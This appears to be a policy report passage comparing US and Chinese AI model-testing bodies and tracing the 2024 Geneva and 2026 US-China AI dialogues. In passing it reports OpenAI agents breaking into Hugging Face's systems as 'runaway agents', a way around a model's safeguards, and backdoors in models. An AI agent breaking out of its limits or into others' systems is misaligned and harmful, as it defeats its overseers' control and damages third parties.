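CAISI's leadership changed three times in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Asia Society attributes this to his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and in November there was still no permanent director. The dismissal of Burns is a particularly bad sign for the supply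 of trained people, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test their models. If having worked for a company in a dispute with the government disqualifies a candidate, the government has even fewer people to choose from.

CAISI's results have also become harder to see. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the pause with two White House officials in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He valued the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and wanted publication to resume.

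The pause may not have covered everything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official web page, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. A single assessment is weak evidence of a policy, but if the center now publishes its findings on Chinese models and not on American ones, Chinese experts will have reason to see its reports as a tool for competing with China.

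CAISI's mandate is to assess the systems of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors in them, and "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) listed tracking the competition with China among the center's main tasks. A Chinese laboratory asked to compare test results with CAISI would therefore be dealing with an agency whose job includes looking for flaws in Chinese models.

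Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the fall, officials at the center were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Supporters think the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It would help a dialogue with China by bringing the testers closer to people who can make decisions, but it would also give the Chinese side less reason to believe their results.

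### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

The Energy Department tests for a narrower danger. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. In the summer of 2026, Asia Society described the NNSA and the laboratories as the only parts of the government that regularly ran classified evaluations of frontier models.

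The government and Anthropic together built classifiers, programs that try to recognize dangerous nuclear conversations. They are sharing the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies can use it.

Asia Society thinks nuclear, chemical and biological misuse may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange with China, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss, because each country suspects the other of carrying them out. The national laboratories also have some experience of working with Chinese weapons scientists, from an exchange in the 1990s. But that exchange ended in allegations of spying, and sharing tests of what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons could also expose secrets. Examiners have to know which details matter for building a bomb to tell a dangerous answer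 from a harmless one, and an American who showed a foreign colleague the questions and marking scheme might give those details away. The two sides could more safely compare how they organize such tests and what they do when a model fails.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, 60 days to set up two things.

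In the US, a classified procedure measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a company developing a new model can ask the government whether it is likely to be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure.

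The order does not require any company to take part, and its text bars using this part of it to create a mandatory license. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The 30-day period was also a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

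The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, a consulting role in the design of the new system, which BGR notes was missing from the May draft. But it does not list the department among those the NSA director consults about which models are covered. The procedure also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape human control, would not be covered on those grounds. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and has the standing to be heard, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency is suited to the first stages of a dialogue with China.

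The government soon went further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon had apparently prompted the decision by warning of a way around the safeguards, and that the decision rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

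Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The organization is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, the episode shows that Washington can stop the release of a frontier model, although in June it had no procedure that connected the decision to a test.

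The White House finished the voluntary framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The threshold for covered models is classified, but the framework itself is not (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, which leaves open questions such as whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). An American delegate who doesn't know the answer cannot tell Chinese counterparts what kind of joint testing Washington would allow.

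Since then the administration has relied more on the companies to check themselves. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents, but its term is only 120 days and would end in February 2027 (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

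In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with standards for internal controls to follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors could increase the number of Americans who know how to examine a frontier model. But they would work for the companies, so the government would need a way to learn what they found before it could use their findings in talks.

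### China's laboratories and the network that links them

CnAISDA made its public debut in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. The senior figures behind it included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The network does no testing itself. Its members include a Tsinghua institute that studies AI governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and CCID, a think tank tied to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Three other members matter more for testing.

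Asia Society credits only a few Chinese institutions with building a real ability to evaluate models: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and Western specialists. CAICT has practical experience in testing and standards.

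Asia Society also counts the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance among the institutions that are learning to evaluate models. The institute opened in February 2025 under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Zeng is one of the few people in either country with both technical knowledge and diplomatic experience.

Staff numbers and spending for model testing are much harder to establish at these institutions than at CAISI. Asia Society's survey of them contains no figures for staff or funding. Even the total budget of a body like the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a poor guide to its spending on testing for danger, because a laboratory that builds AI systems spends most of its money on other things. It is therefore unclear whether China spends more or less on this work than the $10 million or $15 million that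 the United States gives CAISI.

China has an official list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its national cybersecurity standards committee and its computer emergency response center issued the framework in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Version 2.0, issued on September 15, 2025, covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. It also introduces a way to grade risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks and a natural starting point for technical talks.

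China has been more open than the United States on this subject, which is unusual in security matters. American officials can read how Chinese regulators classify AI risks, but Chinese officials cannot find out the NSA's threshold for when a model is dangerous enough for the government to act. The two documents are not equivalent, however, because a classification only identifies which dangers testers should look for.

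Unlike any American testing body, the internet regulator can also require developers of large language models to go through registration, including a security assessment, before they offer their services to the public. So China already has the kind of compulsory checkpoint that the American order rules out. But the regulator's main concern is control of information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A checkpoint designed to catch politically unacceptable answers might let through a model that avoids such answers but is very good at hacking into power stations.

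The laboratories that could spot such a model have weaker connections. CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with leading Chinese AI companies, but Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with them as CAISI's testers do with American companies. The laboratories also do not appear to have the links to biosecurity specialists and police cyber units that they would need to test models under classified conditions. Some of this work may be going on in secret.

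### Five functions and who performs them

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) agrees with Asia Society that both countries have a gap between expertise and authority. Asia Society divides the governance of frontier models into five functions. The table uses these functions and adds the American changes since June.

| Function | United States | China | What no body does |
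|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and others | Test for all the main dangers and also decide on release |
| Security review | NSA for cyber abilities; CISA and the National Cyber Director for defense | Internet regulator; Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Review biological risks and loss of control with clear authority |
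| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Weigh commercial gains against test results by a settled procedure |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the 2026 dialogue; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry on trade | Direct the testers in its own country |
| Political decision | The president and his advisers; the Super Intelligence Force for now | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee | Receive test results through a permanent channel |

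Both countries have at least one body, and usually several, responsible for each function. The problem is coordination between those bodies. If CAISI found that an unreleased American model could shut down a hospital network, it could tell the company and other agencies. The NSA might declare the model covered, the Commerce Department could restrict exports, and the president could ask the company to delay its release. No public document specifies who would then decide whether to warn China or how much to disclose.

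A laboratory in Shanghai that made a similar discovery could inform the science or industry ministry, but the Foreign Ministry could not order it to share the result. A report through the internet regulator would probably reach the top faster, because Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest associates, oversees the cyberspace bureaucracy. China's system may therefore be better at getting a warning to top leaders once the right office has it. But the regulator might not understand a warning about, say, biological weapons, because its expertise is in online content and network security.

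The gap takes a different form in each country. The United States has a government agency, CAISI, with experience of testing frontier models, but has underfunded it and recently kept it out of the main decisions. China has a regulator with legal power over what companies may offer, but the people who know most about frontier risks work elsewhere. The United States could narrow its gap fairly quickly by giving CAISI a defined role in the system it has just built. China would first have to choose which of its laboratories to trust, and persuade the ministries that back the others to accept the choice.

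### When an agency faces a network

The difference in form matters most when the two governments need to act together. Suppose an AI agent built on a Chinese model starts attacking computers in both countries, and Washington asks Beijing whether the model's developers have seen similar behavior. CAISI can examine the model and report a finding as part of the US government. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy might both run tests and get different answers. CnAISDA could pass both answers along, but it couldn't settle the disagreement or declare either one China's position.

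Routine exchanges would also be difficult. An agreement to protect confidential test methods needs a signatory that can enforce it, and a network of independent institutions cannot easily promise that all its members will keep a secret. In 2025 the US Commerce Department also put one member, the Beijing Academy, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations. An official would therefore have to consult export lawyers before sending the academy testing software.

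Asia Society hopes the 2026 dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing in a few institutions with more power. Beijing might do so if it had a concrete task for them. But it also has reasons to keep several laboratories involved, since they can check one another's results and no single ministry gains control of the subject.

The Chinese side has an equally practical complaint. A laboratory director trying to build a working relationship with CAISI in 2026 would have had to start again with a new head in April and another in July, after which the center changed its name. CAISI is easier to find than its Chinese equivalent, but it has not been a more reliable partner. Any plan to pair the testing bodies would have to deal with both problems.

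### The scientists who already meet

Scientists from the two countries have begun talking without waiting for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, is the main contact between AI safety specialists on the two sides. Participants issued joint statements after meeting at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Some statements set out "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or be allowed to do.

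Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another senior Tsinghua computer scientist, signed red-line statements with Western colleagues. Yao is also one of the people behind CnAISDA, so the meetings connect Western scientists directly to the Chinese testing network. This makes the series a useful complement to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which has few technical researchers.

The connection is weaker on the American side. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international summits that both attended. A Chinese scientist at these meetings may know the people who test models in Shanghai, while the American participants may have no way to get an idea into CAISI's work. Agreeing on a red line is also easier than agreeing on how to tell whether a model has crossed it. A statement that no AI should help build biological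 weapons can win signatures quickly, but deciding how much help is too much requires tests, and the testers would have to agree on what counts as passing.

Xiao takes the scientists' meetings as evidence that the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse are "less technical than political". She argues that experts already discuss many of the issues and need a calmer political climate, with no new sanctions just before a round of talks. In the same article, she also writes that both governments still have to build significant capacity of their own. These claims are consistent if she means that the experts exist but the governments have not organized themselves to use them.

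Even unofficial contact is becoming harder. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some have to worry that taking part in a technical discussion could make it harder to travel or damage their institution. She recommends meeting virtually or in third countries. Governments that want their testers to learn from each other could remove some of this risk, while giving up almost nothing, by promising that attendance will not count against visa applicants.

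### The dispute over access

Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it. Asia Society reports that in Washington this can easily sound like a request for American technology. Both the researchers' argument and this interpretation of it have some basis.

The Chinese researchers are right on the technical point. CAISI asks companies for models with the safeguards removed because testing only the public version can miss dangerous abilities. A Chinese tester limited to the public version of an American model could miss them too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could not responsibly confirm an American claim that a model was safe just by reading the company's report.

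But a model without safeguards is also the most dangerous version to hand over, because it could help its new owner find weaknesses in American networks. Even access through an ordinary online account raises suspicion of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A thorough test needs many questions and answers, so it might look like an attempt to copy the model. American officials were already arguing over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models when Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026.

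Access to models is also uneven. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai or Beijing for permission. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, and in June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's. Chinese experts can fairly complain that the United States tests their country's models and publishes the results while offering nothing comparable in return. An American might answer that Chinese companies chose to release their models for commercial reasons.

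Mutual suspicion now affects testing too. CAISI looks for backdoors in Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, according to Xiao. American companies' close cooperation with their government adds to the impression in Beijing that they have become part of the American security system. But models from one country can also help protect the other. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July.

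The two countries could avoid part of the dispute by exchanging testing methods without sharing the models themselves. Each side would test its own models and share its methods and results. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, has proposed exchanges on evaluation methods and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. But she added that China would not accept "being folded passively into" reviews that the United States alone had defined, according to the Concordia AI newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

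Her condition seems reasonable, and the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is an example of how to meet it, since each team wrote its own definitions before the two teams compared them. But without access, neither side could check whether the other had run its tests honestly or left out the worst results, so each would have to trust the other's description of its methods. An exchange of methods would also have to begin with subjects other than cyberattacks, because the American procedure for measuring a model's ability to carry them out is classified.

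## The official talks of 2024 and 2026: who was sent

Any exchange of testing methods would need the approval of both governments, which have twice tried to set up official talks on AI. In 2024 they sent diplomats and White House staff, who met once. In 2026 they gave the job to the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier. These two can commit their governments to much more than the 2024 delegates could. Within a week of their first session on AI, the two countries had agreed on an incident channel. But both men work mainly on economic policy, and neither government has announced that the round due in November took place.

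### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

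Chhabra and Center worked on technology in general, including China's use of it, while Yang managed relations with the United States and several other countries. Yang was therefore not a counterpart to either American. The US Commerce Department also took part. China also brought officials who dealt with AI at home. By its own account, its delegation included the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. But Yang had no power to tell the other Chinese agencies what to disclose.

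Neither government's public account mentioned a defense official or China's arms control department. Both countries had suitable people, including the heads of their arms control offices, who had met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such talks in years. The governments therefore had one channel for people who understood nuclear weapons and another for people who worked on AI, and neither covered AI in nuclear command.

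The two sides also came to Geneva to talk about different things. The Americans wanted to compare views of the risks. Their officials told reporters beforehand that they were not seeking technical cooperation and would not negotiate over restrictions on technology exports. Afterwards the White House said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. Each side's main complaint was about something the other would not discuss or did not accept, and they issued no joint statement.

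Hass called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He thought the two governments should have agreed beforehand on an agenda and on what they could realistically achieve. Hass had left the NSC years earlier and was judging the meeting from outside, but the two governments' accounts support him. If diplomats had compared agendas in advance, they would have known that one side wanted to discuss export restrictions and the other refused to.

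When the American national security adviser visited Beijing in August 2024, China said the two sides would hold a second round of talks at a suitable time. They had not held one by the time Biden left office in January 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### The Lima statement

Presidents Biden and Xi themselves reached the one agreement on AI from this period. They met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and according to the White House they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

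The first of these sentences covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software in either country falsely reported forty incoming missiles and recommended an immediate launch, and the president had ten minutes to respond. If he gave the order himself, a human would still have kept control of the decision. The statement also does not cover using AI to find the other side's launchers, or attacks on its command network. Biden and Xi did not define "human control", arrange for either side to check the other's compliance, or assign anyone to continue the work.

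Concordia AI's newsletter reported in May 2026 that Sun Chenghao, the CISS scholar who has written for Brookings, had proposed building on the statement in two ways. China and the United States could bring in Britain, France and Russia, and they could work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. The first step would mainly affect Russia, because Britain and France had already joined the United States in a similar commitment. The second is more ambitious and would need experts on each country's command systems, a role that none of the officials who led the Geneva talks held.

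It is uncertain how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the statement. The newsletter describes the statement as a product of that dialogue, while a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), notes only that it followed the talks. The idea predated the meeting. Twelve days earlier, on May 2, 2024, a State Department arms control official had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment as the three Western nuclear powers. Unofficial experts had also agreed on the principle. Once Xi was willing, the two governments only had to agree on the wording of a sentence.

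### From Beijing to a bank in Manhattan

The second attempt began with Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

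By late July, the governments had not settled the agenda, the location or most of the participants, according to AsiaOne. Officials in Beijing expected to spend another month deciding which ministries would send people. One source said China wanted technical rather than political discussions of AI. Analysts expected Beijing to ask about Anthropic's Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, thought the two sides might define basic terms, such as "frontier model", at the first meeting.

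The American side had other priorities. In May, Bessent had said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

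On Sunday, September 20, the two sides met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank lent the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown. Bessent came with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Vice Premier He Lifeng came with Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday.

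Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He told reporters that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Greer said the discussion did not cover chip export controls, a subject that China had raised in Geneva and still wanted to reopen. China did not say publicly that day whether it accepted the proposal.

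The next day Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and common understandings about runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong news site. He also blamed OpenAI's management rather than its agents for the break-in at Hugging Face. This fits the American preference for letting laboratories police themselves, but self-policing creates a problem for the emergency line, because a government can warn its rival about a runaway agent only if the company that built the agent has told the government.

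China's Commerce Ministry reported the talks as part of its trade diplomacy. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said on September 24 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. He said follow-up would also go through the same mechanism.

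Trump and Xi then met in Washington and approved both the dialogue and the incident channel, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence". When Xinhua reported on the Shenzhen summit in November, it used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump had said. Triolo had hoped the talks would settle some basic terms, but the two governments' public statements use different names for the technology.

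### What happened to the November round

On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to China's "competent authority" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Chinese spokespeople often deflect questions this way, so the answer may mean little. Still, her ministry had led the Geneva delegation and had announced the new dialogue in May.

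Bessent raised expectations again on November 10, when he said in a speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the United States planned to make superintelligence a focus of its talks with China in Shenzhen.

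Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave November as the date of the next round. As of December 5, neither government had published a date, participant list or result for that round. Officials may have met quietly on the sidelines of the summit, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

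The summit did produce one new claim about military AI, and it came from the Treasury Secretary. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
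- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version might rule out guns, carried by many warships, that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. The second would allow them to fire this way, as long as nobody considers it a major action. Under the third, a human would have to start an operation, but software could choose every target afterwards. The Pentagon could accept the third version without changing its policy on autonomous weapons, while the first might require it to redesign some of those weapons.

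Bessent was speaking on television, so it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty's, but no official text has replaced them. Xinhua did not mention military decisions in its account of the meeting. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A weapons specialist in the delegation could have told Bessent that the three versions differ and asked the Chinese side which one it had accepted.

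None of the officials publicly named in either attempt came from a defense ministry or an arms control office. Neither government has published the names of its working-level team in New York, so those teams may have included such people.

| | Geneva, 2024 | 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | NSC technology director and State Department technology envoy | Treasury Secretary, with the trade representative |
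| Chinese lead | Foreign Ministry department head for North America and Oceania | Vice premier, with the trade negotiator |
| Place in the relationship | Separate talks on AI | Part of the economic and trade consultations |
| Defense or arms control officials named | None | None |
| Sessions announced as held | One | One, in September |
| Agreements | None at the meeting; the presidents' statement in Lima six months later | Incident channel and further dialogue, approved by the presidents within a week |

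### What the trade channel can and cannot do

He Lifeng oversees economic policy and is a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. He also used to run the planning commission that shapes much of China's policy on the AI industry. If he wants the internet regulator and the industry ministry to prepare a common position, he can call in their ministers, whereas Yang Tao would have had to ask their staff for help.

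Bessent has similar advantages. Trump listens to him, he sits on the Super Intelligence Force, and the June executive order gave his department a part in designing the new testing arrangements. The Treasury also has some specialists who review foreign investments in American technology companies and enforce limits on American investment in Chinese AI. They know which companies matter and who owns them, but their work does not require them to judge whether a model can break into a power station or how a Chinese commander would use one.

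The trade channel also meets regularly. Officials who have attended eight rounds know each other, and each side has staff who can arrange the next one. A separate dialogue on AI would have to develop those relationships and that staff support from scratch, which the Geneva talks did not last long enough to do.

However, the AI talks now depend on trade relations. The current tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng. If it collapsed, the two sides might stop meeting, and the AI dialogue would lose its venue because of a trade dispute. China has suspended a security dialogue over a separate dispute before, when it halted arms control talks in 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan. But the link to trade could also protect the AI talks, since neither government would lightly abandon a channel it also uses to negotiate tariffs.

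Trade officials may also be tempted to bargain with safety measures. Greer's decision to exclude chip controls protected the incident channel from such bargaining, at least on the American side. But He Lifeng and Li Chenggang have good reason to raise chips in the same meetings, and a Chinese offer to share information about dangerous models could easily lead to a request for export licenses. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

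Bessent and He Lifeng are well placed to decide to create a warning line and order agencies to use it. They could also agree to require companies in both countries to report certain incidents. They are poorly placed to define human control of a weapon or negotiate over AI in nuclear command, because those talks would need military officers and arms control specialists who do not normally work for either man.

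### What the foreign ministries have left

Washington chose the Treasury after its traditional foreign policy staff had shrunk. In May 2025 the administration removed more than a hundred people from the NSC, which had supplied one of the Geneva delegation's leaders. That July the State Department laid off more than 1,300 employees. It also merged the bureaus that had handled arms control and nonproliferation, and set up a Bureau of Emerging Threats whose subjects include AI.

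The department therefore still has an office for each part of the problem. But a new bureau needs time to hire people and learn who matters in Beijing, and layoffs remove experience that nobody can quickly replace. Chhabra could have told Bessent's team what went wrong in Geneva, but he joined Anthropic after leaving government, and the administration may have been reluctant to ask him because of its quarrel with the company.

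The layoffs came after the 2024 talks, so they cannot explain the poor results of those talks. They also do not fully explain the choice of Bessent, because Trump could have told the secretary of state to lead the dialogue and borrow specialists from elsewhere in the government. Instead, he added AI to the work of the team that already negotiated with China on trade.

China's Foreign Ministry has an arms control department and deals with military AI at the United Nations, but it relies on outside experts for much of its technical knowledge. This can work well when diplomats have time to commission a paper from Tsinghua or invite a scholar to explain a term, but it works badly in an emergency or when the other side in a negotiation makes a technical proposal and expects an answer the same afternoon.

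The move to the trade channel may have weakened even this arrangement. The Commerce Ministry now speaks for the September talks, and no public record shows that it has links with CISS comparable to the Foreign Ministry's. Washington may also have moved the subject away from the offices that knew which experts to consult, as several of the most experienced American participants in the unofficial dialogue are former officials of Democratic administrations.

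### Four explanations for Geneva

Hass blames poor preparation for the outcome in 2024. The 2026 talks are a partial test of this explanation, because he and others had publicly drawn the lesson before the talks began. In late July 2026 the governments still had no agenda, and in early September the White House denied that a mid-September meeting was planned. Yet the session on September 20 produced a specific proposal, and the presidents approved it within a week. The officials may have prepared more than they admitted. But if they prepared as little as it seemed, poor preparation does not prevent an agreement when the proposal is simple and both leaders want something to announce.

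Preparation also does not explain why the two governments did not meet again in the eight months after Geneva, before Biden left office. Both knew by the end of that day where they disagreed, and they had time to draw up a better agenda.

A second explanation is that the governments sent the wrong people. In 2024 the official who led the Chinese delegation could neither assess a model nor give orders to those who could. China sent a much more senior official in 2026 and agreement came faster, as one would expect if rank had been the problem. Bessent's three versions of the military agreement are also what one would expect from a delegation with power but few weapons specialists. Still, the presidents chose these men after deciding they wanted a result, so the higher rank may be a sign of greater interest rather than the cause of the agreement.

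Mistrust was at least as strong in 2026 as in 2024. In July, Bessent said the United States was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The head of Nvidia had just resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions would test how far relations had improved. The presidents still met and endorsed cooperation on AI.

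So mistrust alone cannot explain why the Geneva talks failed. Edelman argues that such dialogues require mutual interest but not trust, and compares them to American and Soviet talks during the Cold War. Mistrust still seems to limit what the talks can cover. The governments have agreed to warn each other of incidents, which each can do without revealing much. They have announced no arrangement for examining each other's models, although Bessent has said he expects them to exchange best practices for testing.

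The fourth explanation, that the two sides wanted different things, fits the evidence best. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss risks, while the Chinese wanted to discuss restrictions. By September 2026 Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in had given them a common problem. China wanted to know how Washington would control models like Mythos, and Washington wanted to keep such models from criminals and terrorists. An incident channel serves both aims, although they differ.

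The talks have achieved less where the two governments' aims still differ. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also still objects to export controls. The dialogue can avoid these disputes for a while, but an agreement on how companies must test or release their models would revive both.

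### Capacity or political will

The 2026 talks produced more than the 2024 talks, although the State Department and the NSC had fewer staff by then and Bessent and Greer had less relevant expertise than the Geneva delegation. If this was because the two sides shared an aim, political will mattered more than capacity in getting the talks started. China's capacity probably did not change much in two years, but its leaders put someone more powerful in charge.

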